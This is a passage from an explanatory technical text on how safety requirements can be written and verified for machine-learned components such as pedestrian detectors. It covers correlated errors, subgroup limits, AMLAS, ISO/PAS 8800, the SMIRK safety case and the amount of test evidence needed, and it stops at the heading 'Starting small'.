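Calculations for random failures usually assume that failures are independent, but a learned component's errors tend to occur together. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6. Pai allows the detector to miss the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the system would overlook about 1 sign in 20,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 5,000. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light. In the worst case, the detector misses a tenth of signs in all 12 of their images, and the system overlooks 1 sign in 10.

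Pai accepts that the images are not independent, and therefore considers the random model good enough only for setting the requirement, not for verifying that the component meets it. Engineers need realistic sequences of images for verification. Even then, Ladkin notes, using statistics to evaluate safety-related software is controversial.

Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, notes that systematic failures also occur at random times, because the circumstances that trigger them do. The timing of an error is therefore not enough to classify it as systematic or random. Schäbe is writing about hardware, but a bug that appears only on 29 February behaves the same way. Schäbe also warns that a probability measured under one set of conditions can change, or stop being meaningful, under another.

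*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) avoids the dispute by leaving ordinary failures to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 and analysing the learned model's insufficiencies separately. The model's errors are functional insufficiencies, so this approach fits them better than either of the old classes does.

Whatever they call the errors, engineers need an error rate to decide whether the car is safe enough, and they need to look for causes because some can be removed. The rate depends on the detector's surroundings as well as the detector itself, so it is of little use unless engineers state where and when it applies. A programmer can fix a bug by correcting one line and leaving the rest alone, but retraining the detector on more pictures of wheelchair users can change every weight, and the new detector may miss people whom the old one found. Salay and colleagues note that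 training can produce a very different model even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments.

### When the surroundings or the detector change

A conventional requirement includes the conditions in which it applies. A pressure transmitter, for example, has a stated range, and a reading outside it is easy to recognise. For an automated car, the conditions form the operational design domain, which includes the types of road, the weather and the speeds its designers intend it for. Developers can list such conditions for a learned component too, but its behaviour depends on its training data, which have no clear boundary, so an input outside what they cover is harder to recognise.

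Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe three ways it can arise. The training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly, as when a stop-sign detector was trained on few images of signs in heavy snow. Developers may have used simulated images of rare and dangerous situations, and the simulation may differ from reality. The mix of cases may also change. Training tends to improve performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so a medical system trained at a university hospital can do worse at one that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

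A component can learn the wrong rule from its training examples. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The training data fit the rule "snow means bear", and nobody had written anything to exclude it. A pedestrian detector could come to rely on zebra crossings in the same way. In an ordinary program, a reviewer could find such a rule and delete it.

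A learned component can fail on new kinds of object even within its operational design domain. A detector trained before electric scooters became common would have had no examples of people riding them. Requiring it to report anything unfamiliar only partly solves the problem, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the categories it was given. It may not report a new object that differs from familiar ones only in other features.

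Carmakers also keep changing the detector themselves. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles. They found that documented requirements increasingly fail to match what the systems have learned to do, and that software updates arrive faster than teams can validate them. When a system gains a new ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, expectations about its accuracy and reaction time may never be written into the requirements document. A new camera can change the resolution or field of view that older requirements depend on.

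Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and none of this is evidence that the problems have caused accidents. Teams that build ordinary software also neglect their documents, but an outdated document is harder to correct for a learned component, because nobody can work out how the component currently behaves by reading its code.

### Models trained by someone else

A carmaker that trains its own detector can at least choose the examples. It can require pictures of night scenes, rain and people in wheelchairs, and check the collection against that list. It loses even this control when it adapts a large pretrained model, because another company has already trained the model on a huge collection of material, often from the internet.

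Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a design of this kind in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*. The design would combine camera images, laser measurements and the driver's spoken or typed requests, and could use existing models pretrained on pictures and text. They relate it to ISO 26262 by giving each type of sensor its own branch, so that one can continue if another degrades. They do not discuss where a pretrained model's data came from.

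The safety engineer chose neither the data nor the purpose of the original training. If a model was trained to match pictures with captions, and a caption read "busy street in the rain", the training did not specifically reward detecting a child at the kerb. The carmaker can train the model further on its own labelled images, but this does not reveal what the model retains from the original training. Engineers also buy operating systems they did not write, but they can check those against a description of what each function should do.

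Sharing a model can also undermine redundancy. If two detectors start from the same pretrained model, they may have inherited the same blind spots, so a team could not assume the independence that ASIL decomposition requires. In Kirchner and colleagues' design, the sensor branches feed a common model, and the researchers leave verifying the branches' independence to future work.

### How much of this is new?

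Nolte and colleagues object that engineers blame machine learning for problems that any automated car would have. A car would still face unknown scenarios on public roads even if its developers wrote every rule by hand. Human drivers have no complete specification either. Nobody gives a learner driver a definition of a pedestrian, and the driving test covers only a few streets.

It is true that "pedestrian" lacks a definition. It would be just as hard to define for a programmer as for a training set, and Salay and colleagues suggest that tasks of this kind may require learning from examples. The comparison with human drivers is less reassuring, because an instructor can say "watch out for pedestrians" to a learner who already shares the concept and knows that it includes a person in a wheelchair. A detector has only its examples, and if they show bears in snow, it can learn to recognize the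 snow instead of the bear.

Learning also produces a component that people cannot read. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector without any specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. Nolte and colleagues also accept that some difficulties are specific to AI. Its models can have trillions of parameters, a small change in the input can change the output a lot, and developers have to justify their labels and their choice of data.

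### A learned function that can be specified

Some learned components avoid most of these difficulties. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe an aluminium die-casting plant where a learned detector checks the sensors, network and hardware for faults, and stops the plant if it finds one. The detector uses a decision tree, a series of questions that an engineer can read, and it does not keep learning once it is in use. They conclude that established methods of software quality management are enough to develop and check it.

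When a learned component has few numeric inputs, engineers may be able to check it without reading the model. Suppose a learned function decides whether to trip the reactor from one pressure reading and one temperature reading, each with 4,096 possible values. The specification can require a trip at 10 bar or more, whatever the temperature. A computer can then test all of the roughly 16.8 million pairs of readings and list every violation.

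In a still simpler case, Braband and Schäbe calculate the error rate directly. Their classifier sorts objects into two groups by comparing a single measurement with a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that one group averages 8 and the other 12, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 10. The classifier then puts about 1 object in 32,000 into the wrong group. If the standard deviation is really 0.6, it misplaces about 1 in 2,300. Engineers still have to find out how the measurements are distributed in service, but they know exactly how the classifier will sort each one.

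## How can a safety requirement be written for a learned component?

Engineers can write a testable requirement for a learned component by limiting how often it may fail in stated conditions, without defining everything it has to recognise. For a pedestrian detector, they would limit the share of encounters in which it misses someone, instead of requiring it to find every pedestrian. They then have to show that a detector within this limit makes the car safe enough, which they often do poorly.

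### From the car to the detector

Suppose a carmaker decides that an automated car may fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours. Suppose also that a conflict, in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, arises once in 100 hours. Ten million hours then contain 100,000 conflicts, and the car may miss only one of them:

*highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable failures per hour ÷ conflicts per hour = 0.0000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.00001*

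The same kind of division gave the reactor trip its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Here, the calculation assigns the whole failure allowance to the detector, which can miss 1 conflict in 100,000. If half the allowance had to cover failures of the brakes and the computer, the detector could miss only 1 in 200,000.

Developers, however, usually measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian in a single video frame. Suppose it misses 5% of the time, and the car receives ten frames before it must brake. If one detection is enough and the misses are independent, the detector would overlook a pedestrian in all ten frames in only about one in 10 trillion conflicts.

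But the ten frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, the car misses at least 1 conflict in 1,000, which is 100 times too many. All three detectors below miss 5% of frames:

| How the misses are spread | Conflicts missed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across frames | 1 in 10 trillion | Far below it |
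| 1 pedestrian in 1,000 missed in every frame, other misses independent | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times too high |
| 1 pedestrian in 20 missed in every frame, no other misses | 1 in 20 | 5,000 times too high |

Average accuracy is the wrong quantity for a safety requirement because it can be the same for a detector that might occasionally miss anyone and one that always misses certain people.

### What the requirement has to state

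A requirement can expose the second kind of detector by setting separate limits for subgroups. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 500 of the pedestrians in conflicts, and the detector misses half of them in every frame. These misses account for the whole excess in the table's second row, yet they add only 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate. Separate limits also protect against a change in how common each subgroup is. A detector that meets the limit both by day and at night will still meet it in winter, when more driving happens in the dark.

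Distance and timing matter because a late detection may be useless. The car in the earlier example needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h. At ten frames a second, it travels another 14 metres while it collects ten frames, so the detector has to start recognising the pedestrian 33 metres away. The car will hit a pedestrian first recognised at 15 metres, but an ordinary accuracy score still counts that detection as fully correct.

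The requirement should also count whole encounters instead of single frames. With these changes, and with illustrative figures, it might read:

> At speeds up to 50 km/h, the detector shall report a pedestrian in the car's path in at least 5 of the 10 frames taken as the car approaches from 33 to 19 metres. It shall fail to do so in no more than 1 encounter in 100,000. This limit applies separately to day and night, and to adults, children and wheelchair users.

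The car waits for five detections because a car that braked after a single detection would also brake for shadows and posters. A second requirement would limit these false detections, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Testers can apply both requirements to recorded encounters without a general definition of a pedestrian, provided they agree on who is in the recordings. Confirming the first requirement would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss for each group.

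Context can matter as much as accuracy. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, does not directly measure safety. Missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one, but both misses lower recall equally.

### Deriving a limit for a single image

Developers still want a numerical requirement for single images, because they train and compare detectors on single images. Pai shows how to derive one for the system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. An earlier safety assessment had allowed the learned component to miss a sign on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai assumes that an aircraft passes two signs per flight, which halves the limit to 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

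The aircraft's movement determines how many images are available. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images.

Since the system needs 6 detections to confirm a sign, it overlooks the sign if it misses it in 7 or more images. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then:

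*probability of overlooking the sign = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ*

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result equals 1 in 5,000 when *p* is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the detector must have a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

Pai also proves that a yes-or-no detector's probability of failure equals its generalisation error, a measure that machine-learning developers already use. Generalisation error is a model's average error on new data, with each mistake counted here as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Safety engineers and developers can therefore set limits on the same number.

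The model's requirement depends on how many detections the system needs to confirm a sign, which is a design choice outside the model. By the same formula, the detector would be allowed to miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if seven were needed. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai has not yet included false alarms in the derivation, and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

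Pai keeps the limit of 1 in 5,000 signs as a separate requirement because real images are correlated. The per-image figure is a useful target for developers, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe.

### Writing down part of the concept

None of these requirements defines a pedestrian. Engineers can still write a partial specification, which states some things that must be true without giving a complete definition. Salay and Czarnecki proposed this approach, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider it viable. One suggestion is to describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe, a stick figure that can bend only in certain ways. A simpler rule is that pedestrians do not fly. A system cannot find pedestrians with this rule, but it can use the rule to reject a "pedestrian" that the detector reports in the sky.

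Some researchers build such rules into the training itself, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. Nobody has settled how much partial specification is enough, however.

#### If a human can see it

Another kind of partial specification uses people as the benchmark. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the component's either. This is a robustness requirement, which limits how much performance may suffer when conditions vary.

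Each change to an image gets a score from 0 to 1. A change that people cannot see, or that improves the image, scores 0, and one that destroys nearly all the visual information scores close to 1. Eight changes, including frost, blur and altered brightness, were chosen using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. About 2,000 people then saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car.

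People's accuracy did not fall until frost reached 0.84 on the scale, but random colour changes began to affect it at 0.48. The requirement for frost is therefore that the component's accuracy shall not fall with any amount of frost up to 0.84. A second requirement, for consistency, is that the component shall give the same answer before and after a change as reliably as it does for barely altered images. Testers can check consistency without labelling any images, because they only compare the component's answers with each other.

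Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a widely used model whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1% with added noise. Others did much worse, including one whose accuracy on low-resolution pictures fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Developers had not trained these models on the full range of changes, so the results do not show that the requirements cannot be met.

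The benchmark limits how far accuracy may fall but sets no minimum accuracy. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a model passes even though it is right on only a third of images, both before and after a change in brightness. A carmaker would therefore also need a limit on missed pedestrians. It would need a new experiment too, since people's ability to spot cars in still pictures is weak evidence of how well they see pedestrians in traffic.

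### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

A team needs a process for producing these requirements and the evidence for them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a six-stage process and templates for the safety case. Each stage ends with an argument that becomes part of the safety case. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

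ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a similar lifecycle for cars, though only as a publicly available specification and not a full standard. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a detector of road signs for BSI. The table sets the stages of AMLAS beside the corresponding work in this case:

| AMLAS stage | What the team does | In the road-sign case |
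|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system and its surroundings, and gives the component its safety requirements | Limits on missed, false and misplaced stop signs |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into requirements that developers can test | A minimum score for the model, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Writes data requirements and collects separate data for development, internal testing and verification | About 52,000 images from German roads |
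| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that had no influence on training | Tests with difficult images, including haze |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the complete system | Outside the case |

Under ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the lifecycle continues after the car is on the road. Carmakers collect data from cars in use, periodically reassess the safety argument, and retrain and reapprove the model where necessary.

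#### What the data must contain

Both processes treat the data as something that needs requirements of its own. Hawkins sorts them into four groups, with these examples for the road-sign detector:

- Relevance: the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs used in the UK.
- Accuracy: each labelled box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Balance: each type of sign must have the same number of images.
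- Completeness: the images must cover every workable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage.

A reviewer can check these requirements before anyone trains a model. In this case the team found German signs that do not exist in the UK and removed them. It merged the rare warning signs for particular animals into one class, used fewer of the many speed-limit signs, and generated artificial images of heavy rain to fill a gap. The checks cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as a sign covered in snow.

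#### From three requirements to one score

The vehicle's safety analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many frames it needs and its stopping distance. Hawkins explains these factors without giving figures, and arrives at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, keep false detections below 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

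At ten frames a second, a 1% false detection rate would produce a false stop sign about every 10 seconds. The car's decision software therefore has to wait for repeated detections or check the location against a map.

The next step replaces all three requirements with one, that the detector's mean average precision be at least 0.90. This score combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs. Developers like a single score because it makes models easy to compare, but it can hide a failure. Suppose a detector never raises a false alarm and draws perfect boxes, but finds stop signs in only 90% of frames. It scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

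Hawkins states that engineers must justify the 0.90 against the three original requirements. This includes converting errors in a box's position into metres on the road. The case describes the task but does not carry it out.

Verification can also change the original requirements. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a level of 0.5 on the test's haze scale. If the car may encounter thicker fog, the developers can improve the model, or the system engineers can restrict the car to lighter fog.

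### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the first complete safety cases for a learned component, with public software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The system also checks for unfamiliar or implausible inputs before the car brakes.

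The main requirement is that the car shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, for whom the driver can still brake. The "only if" covers braking for no reason, which the driver can do almost nothing about. The team broke this down into requirements for the detector:

| Property | Requirement for objects less than four seconds away |
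|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% within 80 metres |
| Missed pedestrians | No more than 7% within 50 metres |
| False detections | No more than 1 per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
| Sequences | In 99% of sequences of five frames, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one frame |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second |

The distance and time limits are consistent, because a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. A detector could meet the average requirement and still fail the requirement on sequences. If it missed 7% of frames independently, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, four times the share allowed. The sequence requirement still allows the detector to fail in 1 sequence in 100, which is acceptable only because the driver remains in charge.

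Borg and colleagues limited the operating conditions to a car driving on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. They generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They varied the distance and direction in both sets, and also the speed of the pedestrians.

Only eight human figures were available, and the team divided them between the datasets. They trained the detector on two men and a woman, and verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a road worker who were not in the training data. Using different figures tests learning better than using new pictures of the same ones, but three figures represent very little of the variety of people on a real road.

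The team judged its evidence sufficient for these conditions, but the safety case was still large, containing 34 documents, datasets and other items. The team also drew lessons for other developers. Simulated images were of limited use as examples of objects other than pedestrians. The usual measures of object detection were so unintuitive that the team needed training in them. The formula for choosing the best model involved trade-offs that everyone on the project had to agree on.

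### Newer cases beyond cameras

Requirements are easier to write for learned components that produce a measurable quantity. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a component that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

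The researchers started with ISO 26262's list of ways in which a sensor can fail, such as getting stuck at one value or drifting by a constant amount. They assigned each failure either to the learned component or to a simple monitor beside it. They then corrupted the component's inputs by fixing single bits at 0 or 1. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate and temperature faults the smallest. Some of the temperature faults had distorted the input data the most, so an engineer could not have predicted this result from the size of the input errors.

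Skoglund and colleagues do not derive a numerical limit for the estimate's error, although such a requirement would be simple to write, for example that the estimate shall never be more than 5 percentage points below the true charge. Their data also come from discharging batteries, while the danger comes from overcharging. They expect the results to apply to charging too, but this would need testing.

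#### Learning by trial and error

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to write requirements for, in the third stage the team instead plans how the component will train, how developers will test it, and how a separate team will verify it. The developers do not see the verification plan.

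The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. The verification team tested it from 500 random starting positions and then from 250 close to the obstacle:

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
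| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of trials | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements from random starts but failed two of them in a targeted test near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The targeted test revealed failures that the random starts had missed, which is also the purpose of setting a limit for a subgroup.

Even the second result for random starts does not show that the vehicle met the requirement, which sets a maximum of 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The reported 15.5 steps is an average, and a vehicle that spent no time in unsafe zones in half its trials and 31 steps in the other half would have the same average.

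### Who connects the model to the system?

The weakest part of these cases is the link between the model's requirement and the system's goal. SMIRK's 93% came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked in simulation that this figure worked for their system, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. The 0.90 for road signs still needs justification. Pai derives a figure, but only by assuming an independence that real images lack.

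The processes leave this gap partly because each covers only one side of it. Imrie and colleagues explain that AMLAS assumes the requirements given to the component are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the overall safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise starts from requirements set for the whole vehicle, and ISO states that AI is too varied and changing too quickly for the specification to detail what would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, the latter of whom co-wrote AMLAS, call the lack of guidance on writing and assessing these requirements a significant gap.

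The engineers responsible for the vehicle's safety have to do this job, because the developers of a detector do not know how often conflicts arise or how quickly the brakes act. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest that these engineers write a satisfaction argument, which explains why meeting the lower requirement achieves the higher one. For the pedestrian detector, they would have to justify the assumption of one conflict in 100 hours. If the car worked in a city centre and met a conflict every 20 hours, the detector could miss only 1 in 500,000. They would also have to show that five detections out of ten are enough to make the car stop in time.

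An imperfect threshold still has some value because it gives developers a target and testers a pass mark. Tests of the complete car can later show that it was too lenient. SILs also rest partly on convention, but the software techniques for a SIL come from a shared standard, while each team chooses its own threshold for a learned model.

Maintaining the argument also takes a lot of work. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) object that the evidence AMLAS needs is complex and expensive to produce, that few tools exist to automate the process, and that AMLAS concentrates more on development than on operation. Their own framework is for end-to-end driving models, in which one large model handles most of the processing from sensor data to driving decisions. Such a car may have no separate pedestrian detector to set a miss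 rate for. The carmaker could instead require the whole car to stop in time in all but 1 conflict in 100,000. Developers would then not have to convert the goal into a score for a model, but they would find it much harder to work out why a test failed.

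## How much evidence would show that a learned component meets its requirement?

A carmaker would need about 300,000 independent conflicts without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a pedestrian detector misses no more than 1 conflict in 100,000. At the rate assumed when the limit was derived, one conflict every 100 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving, or 34 years for a hundred cars running day and night.

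### The zero-failure rule

If a detector misses each conflict with probability *p*, and the conflicts are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 299 drivers for a C1 controllability rating come from the same rule, since 3 ÷ 299 is about 1%.

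The 95% describes the test, not the detector. A detector that is worse than the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. If a detector passes, the probability that it meets the limit also depends on what engineers knew about it before the test.

A detector that misses 1 conflict in 200,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 300,000 conflicts. The carmaker could plan a test that allows one miss, but that would take about 474,000 conflicts, or about 630,000 to allow two.

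Showing that a component meets separate limits for subgroups takes much more driving still. If wheelchair users make up 1 in 500 of the pedestrians in conflicts, it would take 15 billion hours of ordinary driving to produce 300,000 conflicts with them.

### What breaks the rule

The rule counts only independent conflicts, and a test fleet may not collect many. Suppose the 300,000 conflicts involve 30,000 people, each of whom crosses in front of the car ten times in the same clothes and light. In the worst case, the detector gives the same output all ten times, so the test has only 30,000 independent results and supports a limit of 1 in 10,000. Replaying a recording adds no evidence, because a fixed detector always gives the same output for the same images.

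The test conflicts also have to resemble those the car will meet in service. Suppose a detector never misses by day but misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 at night, and only 5% of the test conflicts happen at night. The detector has a 22% chance of passing without a miss. If 40% of conflicts in service happen at night, it will miss 1 pedestrian in 25,000 overall, four times the limit.

Software updates cause a different problem, because the record belongs to the old version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, first objects to mileage calculations on the grounds that every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. Its second objection is that the surroundings keep changing too. A carmaker that updated its detector every two weeks would need about 89,000 cars running continuously to collect 30 million hours between updates.

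The count should restart after even a small change because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time and see no failure from it. Retraining a detector can change every weight, so engineers have even less reason to assume that the old results still hold.

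The carmaker also has to notice the misses. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the car drives on and the log may show nothing unusual. The carmaker therefore needs a second way to tell whether a pedestrian was there, such as having people review the recordings, and that method must be wrong much less often than once in 100,000 conflicts.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

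Engineers ran into these limits with ordinary software long before they used learned components. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli called any failure rate below one in 10 million hours "ultrareliability", so the pedestrian requirement lies at the edge of that region.

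They also examined a possible shortcut called a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's failure rate from the bugs testers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

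Faster testing helps in some cases. By Butler and Finelli's formula, testers who can try ten inputs a second would need only 1.3 years to test a system that receives one input a day in use. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls and similar systems receive inputs many times a second. A carmaker can also replay recorded conflicts faster than real time, but it runs out of different ones.

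Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because each remaining fault is harder to find and matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also give a simple formula for an observer with no other knowledge of a system that has run for *t₀* hours without failing:

*chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

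After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 50%. An observer who wants the same chance for the next billion hours must first see a billion hours without a failure.

The functional safety standards do not settle how much evidence is enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software but acknowledges elsewhere that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Ladkin, who helped rewrite the annex on judging software by its operating history, reported in 2022 that almost everyone thought the annex insufficient and that there was a lot of disagreement about what to add.

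### Driving distances

For whole cars, the best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
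|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the zero-failure rule again. The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5%, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

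Replying to this calculation in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Peter Bishop, the critic of SILs, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will go on preventing deaths whoever is driving. About 1 million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

This makes the test practical, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as severe as a human driver's, which may not be true. A car that brakes well for other vehicles but overlooks some pedestrians could have few crashes but many deaths, because pedestrians are less protected than people in cars.

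### Ways to get by with less driving

#### Using what engineers already believe

Before testing a detector, the carmaker knows how the team built it and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian reasoning turns this knowledge into a starting belief, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. But different priors give different answers, and an optimistic engineer can choose one that favors the detector.

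Conservative Bayesian methods limit this freedom. The engineers commit to one statement, for example that they are 80% confident the detector misses no more than 1 conflict in a million. The calculation then makes the least favourable assumptions that fit the statement. If the engineers are right, the miss rate is exactly 1 in a million. If they are wrong, it is only just above the limit of 1 in 100,000, where testing is least likely to expose it. With *c* as the starting confidence, the confidence that the detector meets the limit after *n* conflicts without a miss is:

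*c × e^(−n/1,000,000) ÷ [c × e^(−n/1,000,000) + (1 − c) × e^(−n/100,000)]*

| Starting confidence in 1 miss per million | Miss-free conflicts needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | None |

A well-supported prior can reduce the testing a carmaker needs by more than two thirds. But in the last row the conclusion comes entirely from the prior, so its reliability depends on what the prior was based on.

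Littlewood and Strigini considered the evidence from a development method's good record. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Three successes would justify 80% confidence, and eight would justify 90%. However, a project here succeeds only if its detector misses no more than 1 conflict in a million, and confirming one such success would take about 3 million conflicts. The projects must also be alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They expected good process and failure-free testing together to raise confidence somewhat, but not to the level needed.

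Chen and colleagues describe a more recent framework by Dong and others that combines statistical evidence about a learned component with checks on its robustness. Engineers still have to fill in the framework's arguments and reliability models by hand, and the framework mostly covers the period before release.

#### Testing the rare cases on purpose

A carmaker can stage conflicts with wheelchair users on a test track instead of waiting 15 billion hours for them to appear. It can then measure the miss rate for that group and weight the result by how often such conflicts occur on the road.

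The weighting can also make the requirement too weak. If wheelchair users are in 1 conflict in 500, a detector could miss 1 in 1,000 of them and use up only a fifth of the overall allowance. About 3,000 staged conflicts would demonstrate that rate. The average would be within the general limit, but wheelchair users would face a risk 100 times that limit. Koopman calls such concentrations risk hot-spots and argues that they affect whether people accept these vehicles, whatever the net failure rate.

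Staged tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought of staging.

#### Simulation

A simulator can produce 300,000 conflicts quickly and without danger to anyone, but its results are only as good as the match between simulated and real images, which must be very close. If, in 1 conflict in 10,000, the detector finds the simulated pedestrian but would have missed the real one, the simulation hides ten times as many misses as the requirement allows. To show directly that such mismatches happen in fewer than 1 conflict in 100,000, the carmaker would need to compare about 300,000 real conflicts with simulated ones, and the simulation was meant to make collecting that many real conflicts unnecessary.

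Simulation is much more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. If the detector misses a simulated pedestrian in fog, engineers can check that case with a real camera, and it does not matter much that the simulator's average failure rate is inaccurate.

#### Starting small

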